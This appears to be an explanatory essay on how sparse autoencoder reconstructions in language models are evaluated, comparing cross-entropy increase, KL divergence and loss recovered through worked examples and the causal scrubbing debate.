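# Should sparse autoencoder reconstructions preserve a language model's full output distribution, or only the behaviour that matters?

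## Sparse autoencoders and the substitution test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It encodes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, then rebuilds an approximation of the vector from those features. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as the language of a passage or its sentiment.

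The rebuilt vector only approximates the original, so researchers test it by putting it back into the model and seeing how the predictions change. They disagree about how much of that change an SAE should account for. Some count all of it as behaviour the SAE has failed to explain, while others think part of it is noise that no explanation should have to cover.

The basic recipe dates from 2023 and is still widely used. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its latest collection of SAEs, which it likened to a microscope for its Gemma language models (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

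### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write this for a model with $L$ layers as

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}), \qquad y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f^{(L)}(a^{(L-1)})\big).$$

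Here $x$ is the input, $f^{(l)}$ is the computation that layer $l$ performs, and $a^{(l)}$ is its output activation. The last step produces a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. These are the model's probabilities for each possible next token, called the next-token distribution.

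Most SAEs in this literature work on the residual stream, the vector at each token position that each layer adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many early experiments use, this vector has 768 entries.

Examining the entries one by one reveals little. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that single neurons tend to activate for a range of seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a direction across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. If that is right and only a few features are active on any one token, it should be possible to recover the directions by searching for a large set of them from which a few can rebuild each activation.

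### The autoencoder and its training loss

An SAE has two parts. From here on, $x$ stands for the activation at the chosen layer. The encoder maps it to a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder maps the strengths back to a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is a constant vector plus a weighted sum of these directions. The list of directions, called the dictionary, has many more entries than the activation vector. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,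 2024).

The standard training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer features. Researchers usually hold the decoder directions at length one, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by scaling the strengths down and the directions up. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the loss doesn't include its predictions.

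Researchers measure sparsity by $L_0$, the number of features active at once, averaged over many activations. The penalty above controls $L_0$ only indirectly. Gao and colleagues control it directly with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, so their loss is just the squared error. Gemma Scope 2 uses a third variant, JumpReLU, which zeroes any strength below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features. Its SAEs have about 16,000 to one million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time.

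Exact reconstruction is easy if the features don't have to be useful. It is trivial when as many features can be active as the vector has dimensions. Gao and colleagues also note the opposite extreme, in which an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per activation could match every vector perfectly but would have no structure worth studying. Useful SAEs fall between these extremes, and their reconstructions always have some error.

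One reason is that a few dozen directions from a finite list can reach only a thin slice of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a real activation has no reason to lie exactly in that slice. The sparsity penalty also adds a bias called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active, the activation has strength $a$ along its direction, and the encoder assigns it strength $f$. The loss is then $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the best strength under this loss is always a little too low. TopK and JumpReLU remove this bias, but the encoder is still a rough approximation, because finding the best sparse combination from a given dictionary is NP-hard and the encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a cut-off.

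Some of the error may remain however large the SAE is. Gao and colleagues fitted curves of error against SAE size and training compute, and the fits improved substantially when they included a minimum error that scaling can't remove. They suggest that unstructured noise in the activations would explain this minimum, but they leave open the possibility that the activations contain some other kind of structure.

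The error is also substantial. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on models of up to 70 billion parameters. In these models, a single direction can carry nearly all of the variance in the activations, and the SAEs get high overall scores because they reproduce that direction almost perfectly. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the nine models compared, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

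### Putting the reconstruction back

The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$. Its length is a poor measure of how much it matters, because squared error weighs every direction equally and the later layers of the model do not. A small error in a direction to which those layers are sensitive could change the prediction completely, even if a large error in a direction that doesn't affect them would do no harm. Substitution directly tests how much the error matters. For one layer $l$ and one piece of text, the procedure goes as follows.

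1. Run the model normally and record its next-token distribution $p$ at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text, and pause after layer $l$ with the activation $x$ in hand at each position.
3. Encode $x$ into its few active features, and decode those into $\hat{x}$.
4. Throw $x$ away and put $\hat{x}$ in its place.
5. Run the remaining layers, with their weights untouched, and record the new distribution $q$.
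6. Compare $q$ with $p$.

From step 4 onwards the model has only the features to work with. Anything that the original activation carried in $e$ is gone, unless the later layers can work it out again from what remains. (Adding $e$ back to $\hat{x}$ would restore the original output exactly, since the two sum to $x$. Researchers sometimes do this on purpose, and then treat $e$ as a separate, unexplained part.)

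A single text provides very little evidence, so evaluations average over many. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and left out the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a sequence.

### Measuring the shift

Cross-entropy is the ordinary measure of how well a language model predicts text. If the token that actually comes next is $t$, the model's loss at that position is $-\ln p(t)$, in units called nats. The loss is zero when the model gave $t$ a probability of one, and it grows as the probability falls. The cross-entropy (CE) increase is the average loss after substitution minus the average loss before:

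$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right].$$

It measures how much worse the model predicts the real text when it runs on the reconstruction. This measure is called "delta LM loss" in Gemma Scope 2 and "splice cost" in Delisle and Tan's paper. Delisle and Tan found increases ranging from 0.08 nats for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 nats for Pythia-6.9B. An increase of 0.08 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 8% on average (geometric mean), and 0.24 nats means it falls by about 21%.

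KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes in the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v \in V} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

KL divergence measures how far the distribution after substitution lies from the original one, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Like the CE increase, it is an average of the logarithm of $p/q$. The CE increase takes that average over the tokens that occur in real text, while KL divergence takes it over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the original model assigns to each. KL divergence therefore uses the original model as its reference and doesn't require a correct next token.

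Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the divergence. McDougall and colleagues and the benchmark formula in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) put the original distribution first, while Braun and colleagues put it second. With the original first, the divergence is large when substitution lowers the probability of tokens that were likely under the original model.

Neither number comes with an obvious scale, which is why many papers report loss recovered instead. It takes a third run of the model, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) lays out, in which zeros replace the activation at the chosen layer. Writing $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$, $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ and $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}}$ for the average losses in the three runs,

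$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}}.$$

Deleting the activation makes the model's predictions worse, and this score is the share of that damage the SAE avoids. At a score of 1, the model predicts the text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation. At 0, the reconstruction does no better than a vector of zeros, and below 0 it does worse, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes.

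Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gemma-7B, an earlier Google model, has a normal loss of 2.54 nats, which rises to 19.59 when the residual stream is zeroed at the twentieth layer. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.1 nats at that layer would score 99.4%, because 0.1 is about 0.6% of the roughly 17-nat increase caused by zeroing.

The zero baseline is a convention, used in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with results for more than 200 SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think the average activation would be a better-justified baseline, and *SharedSAE* (2026) uses that instead. For a given model and layer, the choice of baseline changes the scores but not the ranking, because loss recovered ranks SAEs in exactly the same order as the CE increase does. The KL version of the score is one minus the ratio of the KL divergence after substitution to the KL divergence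 after zeroing.

### When only the other tokens move

Imagine a text that reads "She put the kettle on and made a cup of" and continues with "tea". These are invented probabilities for the next token, before and after substitution:

| Next token | Original model | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| coffee | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| cocoa | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

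The correct token has the same probability in both runs, so the loss at this position is 0.51 nats in each, the CE increase is zero and loss recovered is 100%. The KL divergence is $0.25\ln 2.5 + 0.10\ln 0.4$, or about 0.14 nats, because coffee and cocoa have swapped probabilities.

Maybe the model favoured coffee because an earlier sentence set the scene at breakfast. In that case, the reconstruction has dropped information that the model was using, and the loss on "tea" doesn't reflect it. But the preference could also be left over from the network's random starting weights, with no reason that anyone could state. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, scores them by expected loss so that they don't have to account for noise of that kind. The table would look the same in either case, so we can't tell from it whether the SAE has missed something.

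## The argument over what a reconstruction should preserve

Researchers had this argument about explanations of neural networks in general in 2022 and 2023, and about SAEs in particular in 2024. Some think a reconstruction should preserve the model's loss, others its whole next-token distribution, and others whichever behaviour a researcher has set out to explain. A fourth group thinks researchers should judge the features an SAE finds and worry much less about its reconstructions.

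### Matching the loss

The case for loss comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents an algorithm for testing a hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it to produce some behaviour. The algorithm replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap makes no difference, and researchers then check whether the behaviour persists.

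The behaviour is usually the model's low average loss on some dataset. In a 2022 appendix, the Redwood researchers consider a stricter test that compares the full distribution of the model's outputs before and after the swaps. They prefer average loss because an explanation that matched the full distribution would have to include the cause of any noise that helps drive the model's outputs. Under the stricter test, even a randomly initialised model, which does "nothing interesting", would need an explanation.

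An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens illustrates the difficulty. Its loss is about 10.8 nats, roughly that of a uniform guess. The hypothesis that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs fully explains this loss, because shuffling the outputs among the inputs would barely change it. But the random weights do shift the probabilities slightly, by amounts that depend on the input and are the same on every run. An explanation that matched the distribution would have to reproduce all of these shifts, which it could hardly do without copying the weights. The "noise" in this argument is therefore variation that serves no purpose in the model, and it need not be random from one run to the next.

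Trained models can have noise of this kind too. Redwood's example is a network with a single neuron and two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean zero and variance one. The network should output $ax_1^2 + bx_2^2$, but with one neuron it can only compute

$$(cx_1 + dx_2)^2 + k = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2 + k.$$

The first two terms on the right are useful. The term $2cd\,x_1x_2$ is interference, a side effect of making one neuron represent two things. Redwood hypothesizes that the useful terms explain this network's performance and that the interference is unexplained error, so the test replaces the interference on each input with its value on another input.

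The swap doesn't change the expected loss. The interference is uncorrelated with the rest of the network's error, so it adds $4c^2d^2$ to the expected squared error both before and after the swap. But the output on a typical input changes by $2cd$ times the difference between two unrelated values of $x_1x_2$, and the mean square of that change is $8c^2d^2$. The hypothesis is therefore perfect when judged by loss but noticeably wrong when judged by the network's outputs. I think most people would judge it by loss here, because the hypothesis contains everything worth knowing about the network. Redwood adds the condition that the interference must have no structure. If another part of the model were compensating for it, the swap would break the compensation and increase the loss.

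A commenter on the appendix objected that loss can also stay the same when what the network computes changes completely. Suppose a large network has learned $\sin(x)$, and a researcher tests an explanation of it on an unusual subset of the data where every label is zero. An explanation that computes $\cos(x)$ has the same mean squared error on that subset (1/2, over a full cycle), so it recovers 100% of the loss. But the mean squared difference between its outputs and the network's is 1, twice the loss of either.

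One of the Redwood researchers replied that the right metric depends on the question. Squared error against those labels is appropriate for asking why the network performs as badly as it does, and $\cos(x)$ performs exactly as badly. Someone who wants to know why the network computes $\sin(x)$ should measure the distance from $\sin(x)$ instead. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't help with a real model, where the data are too complicated to plot and nobody knows beforehand that the function is $\sin(x)$. However, anyone studying a real model can always compare the reconstruction's outputs with the model's own, which doesn't require labels.

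The cosine example is contrived, but the same failure is easy to produce in working code. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on small artificial programs they already understood. Loss was a good measure at first. They tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses for a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, and the loss after the swaps was higher for hypotheses with more of the order wrong.

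Then they found false hypotheses with perfect scores. One program adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the total, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is either −1 or +1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Swapping in the last number from another list gives these errors:

| Effect of the swap on the last number | Share of cases | Error after the swap |
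|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* and report that it happens mainly when the model performs imperfectly, because the swaps can then improve some outputs while damaging others.

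They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, and Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing this too. It works for the example above because the error changes by 2 in half of the cases, which makes the average absolute change 1 instead of zero. It doesn't work for the cup of tea example in the previous section, where coffee and cocoa traded places without changing the loss on that input.

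Quoting loss recovered as a percentage can also mislead. Redwood's version sets 0% at the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which is very high for a confident model. In Redwood's experiment on a model that checks whether brackets balance, the final hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but its actual loss was 1.22 nats. Giving every sequence a 26% chance of being balanced, which was the share that were, would have had a loss of 0.57. The Redwood researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because the model is very confident and the swaps preserve that confidence even where they make it wrong. That seems fair, but most readers would not expect a hypothesis that recovered 72% of the loss to do worse than a constant guess.

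Loss is most useful for studying why a model predicts well, provided that the model mostly does. Language models only partly meet that condition. Gemma-7B's normal loss of 2.54 nats means that it gives the correct token a probability of about 8% (geometric mean). Much of that loss arises because nobody could predict the text perfectly, but some comes from the model's own mistakes. A measure based on loss is little help in explaining why the model makes one mistake rather than another.

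### Matching the whole distribution

The commenter with the cosine example wanted explanations to have both low loss and outputs close to the original model's. The Redwood researcher answered with another function:

$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x).$$

A model could have three components, two of which produce $\sin(x)$ while the third subtracts it. An explanation with a single $\sin(x)$ component would match every output exactly but leave out two thirds of the mechanism. The researcher pointed to something similar in GPT-2 small, where the components that copy a name from earlier in a sentence have backups.

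Matching outputs do not prove that an SAE has preserved the model's internal computation. Suppose the original activation contains a feature that one later component uses to raise the probability of "coffee" and another uses to lower it by the same amount. An SAE that dropped the feature would have a KL divergence of zero, and a researcher would never learn that either component was there.

But the example doesn't support using loss instead. Two models that give the same output on every input also have the same loss on every input, so any false explanation that passes the output test also passes the loss test. The Redwood researcher conceded that fewer false explanations would pass a comparison of outputs, but argued that loss is meaningful in itself, while people rarely care about KL divergence from the original outputs. They again saw noise as the biggest problem.

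So the case for comparing losses rather than full output distributions rests mostly on concerns about noise, and people argued about it in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. One of them remarked that the appendix's section on the metric was controversial "even among the authors". A commenter asked why anyone would compare two models' losses instead of measuring the KL divergence between their outputs directly. Another option was to keep the original loss function and use the original model's outputs as the labels. For a language model the two options are equivalent, because cross-entropy against the original model's distribution is the KL divergence plus a constant.

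The reply was that researchers often want to explain a single number, such as a model's score on a validation set, so that they can predict whether the model will do well on new data. An explanation that leaves out interference gets many individual outputs slightly wrong, which raises the KL divergence, but knowing about the interference wouldn't help with that prediction. Nor would knowing about a rule of thumb that the model applies to some inputs with no effect on its average performance.

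The first commenter disagreed on both counts. If someone claims that part of a network computes $f$ and it really computes $f + a\,g$, for some other function $g$, then the claim is wrong and the metric should reflect that. Otherwise people could propose any hypothesis they liked and dismiss the discrepancies as small random fluctuations. The commenter also thought that the goal of predicting performance on new data supported the opposite conclusion, because a rule that makes no difference on one dataset might be crucial on the next. For example, a leftover memorised circuit might add harmless noise on the first dataset but ruin performance on the second.

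I find the second half of this more convincing than the first. Everyone agrees that a hypothesis of $f$ is incomplete when the truth is $f + a\,g$, and the question is whether $g$ is worth including. That is an empirical matter, because it depends on how often something with no net effect on one dataset matters on another, and neither side offered measurements. Random interference and a dormant memorised circuit could look identical on the first dataset alone. Running the same test on a second, quite different dataset would be an obvious way to start telling them apart.

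KL divergence also protects less against surprises than the objection might suggest. It detects circuits that change the outputs on the test data without affecting the average loss, but neither KL divergence nor the loss can detect a circuit that never fires on that data.

In 2024 the argument moved to SAEs. Wes Gurnee reported in a post that SAE reconstruction errors increase a model's loss more than random errors do. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this result as showing that the errors are "pathological". Gurnee also called KL divergence conceptually better than loss recovered, arguing that faithful reconstructions should preserve all token probabilities. He wrote that loss recovered can miss changes like the one in the cup of tea example, even when the model's most likely token is completely different.

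A commenter wasn't sure that SAE reconstructions should preserve the full output distribution, and cited the causal scrubbing appendix and its comments. If substituting the reconstruction makes the correct token much less likely, the SAE has probably missed something interesting. It is much less clear that anyone should want an explanation when only the probabilities of "other random tokens" change.

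The commenter was torn because of cases where a model is confidently wrong. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and before the last word the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.90 and Canberra 0.02. With the reconstruction in place, it gives Melbourne 0.90 and Canberra 0.02. The loss is the same in both runs, but anyone trying to find out why the model predicts Sydney would be studying a reconstruction that no longer predicts it. A confident, specific error like this is very unlikely to be noise, and I think it is the best example against using loss alone.

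Gurnee agreed that noise was worth considering but defended KL divergence as a compromise. It is mostly unaffected by changes to tokens that the original model thought unlikely, so it should pick out the more interesting differences. For example, if substitution cuts one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 and spreads the difference over all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.0014 nats. A measure based on squared differences in log-probability would give this tenfold drop the same weight as a drop from 0.5 to 0.05.

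This deals with part of the commenter's worry. KL divergence weights changes by how likely the tokens were, but the commenter was worried about whether the changes mean anything. Coffee and cocoa were both fairly likely, so KL divergence counts their swap in full, even if it's an accident that the model gave coffee the higher probability. A token with a probability of 0.001 at every position would turn up about once in a thousand tokens of generated text. If that token were an insult, a user would care about it much more than 0.0014 nats would suggest.

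Gurnee seems to have recognised that KL divergence is not enough on its own, since he added that the noise problem is a reason to have good baselines, which could determine where the noise floor should be. His position is therefore milder than "preserve all token probabilities" sounds, with exact preservation as the ideal but some amount of KL divergence small enough to ignore in practice. Neither he nor the commenter said how much.

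Matching the full distribution makes most sense for an SAE that many people will use for purposes its makers can't foresee, because nobody has to decide in advance which outputs matter. Braun and colleagues even trained SAEs to preserve the distribution. But this standard is awkward for an untrained model, because an SAE that didn't reproduce the model's meaningless biases towards some tokens would count as having failed to explain something.

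### Matching a chosen behaviour

In their first answer to the cosine objection, the Redwood researcher also suggested deciding what needs explaining and measuring that. Causal scrubbing already allows this, because it can test an explanation of the average of any function of the model's output, though loss is the most common choice.

In the cup of tea example, a researcher who wanted to know whether the breakfast scene made coffee more likely than cocoa could track the log of the ratio of their probabilities. It is $\ln(0.25/0.10)$, or about 0.92, before substitution and −0.92 afterwards. Cocoa is now more likely than coffee, so this reconstruction is useless for that question. Another researcher might only want to know how "kettle" leads the model to predict hot drinks. The three drinks have a combined probability of 0.95 in both runs, so the same reconstruction may be fine for this purpose.

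Choosing a specific behaviour to explain removes the noise problem, because the researcher has defined what counts as signal. Researchers also don't need to agree on a noise floor for the whole vocabulary. This approach works for confident mistakes too, since a researcher can choose to explain the probability the model gives to "Sydney".

The commenter's point about real models also applies to choosing a metric, because someone who doesn't know what a model is doing can't pick the metric that fits it. This matters most when an SAE is used for discovery. Google DeepMind can't list the behaviours that people will look for with Gemma Scope 2, and any list would leave out behaviours that nobody suspects.

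Researchers who can choose their metric can also mislead themselves. The Redwood researcher warned that an explanation that does well on one metric and badly on all the others has probably overfitted to that metric. With an SAE, researchers could easily find some behaviour that survives substitution and report only that one. They can guard against this by choosing the behaviours before running the test.

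Standard benchmarks are one way to decide in advance which behaviour matters. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) measured a model's performance on language benchmarks with the SAE reconstruction inserted. This tests more than a single behaviour, and a fall in a benchmark score is easier to interpret than a number of nats. But a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong misses some changes in the model's output, as loss does. A model that replaced one wrong answer with another would get the same score.

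### Judging the features instead

All three standards apply to the reconstruction, but another commenter on Gurnee's post doubted that reconstruction should be the target. In toy problems, where researchers generate the activations from directions they chose, an SAE can recover those directions closely and still not reconstruct the activations perfectly. Noise in the activations makes the reconstructions worse. The commenter had never found it obvious that reconstruction error should fall to zero as SAEs improve, because researchers could use the directions without putting the reconstruction back into a model.

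The commenter later marked the remark as irrelevant, having misunderstood what Gurnee meant by loss recovered. But the point about features doesn't depend on that misunderstanding. Shrinkage, the bias that comes from the sparsity penalty, shows how it can be true. An SAE with exactly the right direction for a feature will still set its strength a little too low, so its reconstruction will be imperfect even when it correctly identifies which feature is active.

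In another discussion, a commenter compared SAEs to DNA sequencing. If a lab gets only one or two letters of a gene wrong and then makes bacteria express that gene, the bacteria may die. A reconstruction could likewise be a fairly accurate measurement of an activation and still do a lot of damage when it replaces the activation. I think this is a fair reason not to read a CE increase as the percentage of the model that an SAE gets wrong. But the analogy doesn't show that SAEs are accurate measurements, and the commenter admitted to being bothered that they don't recover more of the model's performance.

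Judging the features directly requires some idea of what the right features are. These are known for the toy problems and for board games, where, as *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* notes, researchers have measured the share of known features that SAEs find. For language models, where the right features aren't known, a person or another language model can check whether the texts that activate a feature have something in common, but a feature can make sense to a reader without being one that the model uses.

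There may be no single correct set of features for an SAE to find. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on a Stanford University website, points out that even with zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity, more than one set of features would be possible. Mathematicians know of conditions under which the solution is unique, but real data are unlikely to meet them. This is a problem for every position in the argument, because two SAEs could both preserve the entire distribution perfectly and still have different features.

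If nobody can say which features are the true ones, one alternative is to judge an SAE by whether its features help people do something they couldn't do as well otherwise, such as detecting a topic, correcting a bias or predicting where a model will fail. Some researchers have reached a similar view by giving up on faithfulness. One researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later wrote that interpretability is unlikely to produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models, and that nobody had done so yet. They therefore no longer considered measures of faithfulness very important. If that is right, it is a waste of time to argue over whether an SAE should match the last few hundredths of a nat.

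Judging SAEs by usefulness lets researchers compare them with other methods. They can test whether a detector built from an SAE feature beats a simpler detector without first settling what counts as noise. Usefulness works less well as a standard for claims that something is absent. Suppose a hospital wants to know that a model isn't using a patient's ethnicity to choose a treatment, and a researcher finds nothing about ethnicity among the SAE's active features. That is reassuring only if the information isn't in the reconstruction error, where inspecting the features wouldn't reveal it.

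Some of the error seems to be systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, or length. Larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. In experiments that swapped groups of features between SAEs of different sizes, the larger ones had some features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, so at least part of the smaller SAEs' error is information they missed.

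*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that SAEs introduce some error of their own, and that the part of the error a linear function can't predict might be fundamentally different from the rest. Such error could change the model's predictions without hiding any feature. In the hospital's case, substitution would show whether the recommended treatment changes when the model can use only the SAE's features. If it did, the researcher would still have to find out whether the SAE had dropped the patient's ethnicity or had changed the treatment by adding error of its own.

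## What cross-entropy, KL divergence and loss recovered each count as a change

KL divergence and the CE increase usually give similar results when averaged over the thousands or millions of tokens in an evaluation. KL divergence looks much more sensitive in the cup of tea example because the example uses a single text, and swapping the probabilities of coffee and cocoa leaves the loss on "tea" unchanged. A short derivation shows when the two measures differ over many tokens.

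### When the two measures agree

Texts that begin with "She put the kettle on and made a cup of" don't all continue in the same way. Let $d$ be the true distribution of next tokens, meaning the share of such texts in which each token comes next. As before, $p$ is the original model's distribution and $q$ is the distribution after substitution. The expected CE increase is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ weighted by $d$. Writing $d$ as $p + (d - p)$ splits it into two parts:

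$$\sum_v d(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_v \big(d(v)-p(v)\big)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The measures differ only by the last sum, which is zero if the model's probabilities match the data, because then $d = p$ for every token. Training moves a language model towards this match, since no distribution has a lower expected loss than $d$. The sum also averages out to about zero when the model is wrong but its errors are unrelated to the changes that substitution makes. Over a large corpus, the measures differ where the model is systematically wrong and substitution makes the error larger or smaller.

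For example, suppose that only two tokens can come next and they are equally likely, but an overconfident model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the reconstruction drops whatever made the model overconfident, the probabilities become 0.5 each. The KL divergence is 0.193 nats, because the output has changed. The last sum is −0.416 nats, so the expected CE increase is −0.223 nats, which means the model predicts better than before. Real SAEs can also improve prediction, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a CE increase of −0.20 nats. But the reconstruction can't be used to explain the original model's overconfidence, which is a loss for someone who wants to understand that model.

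The CE increase equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,p)$. In one online discussion, a researcher claimed that a score based on loss was equivalent to the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Another objected that the difference between two models' divergences from the data isn't the divergence between the models. The objection is correct in general, because two models can diverge equally from the data and still differ greatly from each other. But if the original model matches the data, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,p)$ is zero and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,q)$ equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, so the claim is roughly true on average for a good model.

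The two measures agree on text that the model generated itself, because $d$ is then the model's own distribution. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs for chat models on responses that the Gemma models had generated. If the model sampled each token with its normal probabilities, the CE increase on such responses would be roughly the KL divergence, however badly the model predicts human writing.

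### Two changes to the same four probabilities

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to four possible next tokens, and the text continues with the first. One substitution swaps the second and fourth probabilities. Another lowers the first to 0.32 and scales up the other three in proportion.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | CE increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
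| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | |
| After the swap | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| After the cut | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The swap has a KL divergence of $(0.30 - 0.05)\ln 6$, or 0.45 nats. The cut has a CE increase of $\ln(0.50/0.32)$, also 0.45 nats. The cut's KL divergence is much lower because the other three tokens, which together had half the probability, all became more likely. On this text, the cut looks worse by CE increase and the swap looks worse by KL divergence.

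If the model's probabilities are correct, then across many texts with the same beginning, the second token comes next in 30% of them, and the swap raises the loss there by $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats. The fourth token comes next in 5%, where the swap lowers the loss by the same amount. The average increase is $(0.30 - 0.05) \times 1.79$, or 0.45 nats. The cut raises the loss by 0.45 nats in half of the texts and lowers it by 0.31 in the other half, for an average increase of 0.07. Both averages equal the KL divergence, as the equation implies.

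So the complaint that loss ignores changes to the other tokens is right about individual positions but mostly wrong about corpus averages. The exceptions are cases where $d$ and $p$ differ, including both cases debated in the previous section.

The first case is an accidental preference. Suppose coffee and cocoa are actually equally likely to follow "a cup of", and the model prefers coffee only because of its random starting weights. Swapping their probabilities raises the loss by 0.92 nats on texts that continue with coffee and lowers it by 0.92 nats on equally many that continue with cocoa. The expected CE increase is therefore zero, but the KL divergence is 0.14 nats. The Redwood researchers wanted their metric to show no change here, because the preference doesn't help the model predict.

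The second is the confident mistake. Suppose the model gives Sydney 0.90 and Melbourne 0.04 as the capital of Australia, and substitution swaps them. The KL divergence is about 2.7 nats, but the CE increase is zero because the swap doesn't change the probability of the correct word, Canberra. Averaging over more texts won't change that, since the correct word is always Canberra. In the equation, the accidental preference and the confident mistake are both differences between $d$ and $p$, so a metric based on average loss can't exclude the accidental preference without also excluding the confident mistake.

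The measurements in *SharedSAE* suggest that neither case has much effect on corpus averages. It compares ordinary SAEs, each trained for one model, with four ways of using one dictionary for several models at once. For OLMo-2, one of four base models with around a billion parameters each, the results are:

| Method | Loss recovered | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.971 | 0.262 |
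| *SharedSAE* | 0.970 | 0.279 |
| USAE | 0.941 | 0.471 |
| Crosscoder | 0.937 | 0.569 |
| SPARC | 0.933 | 0.522 |

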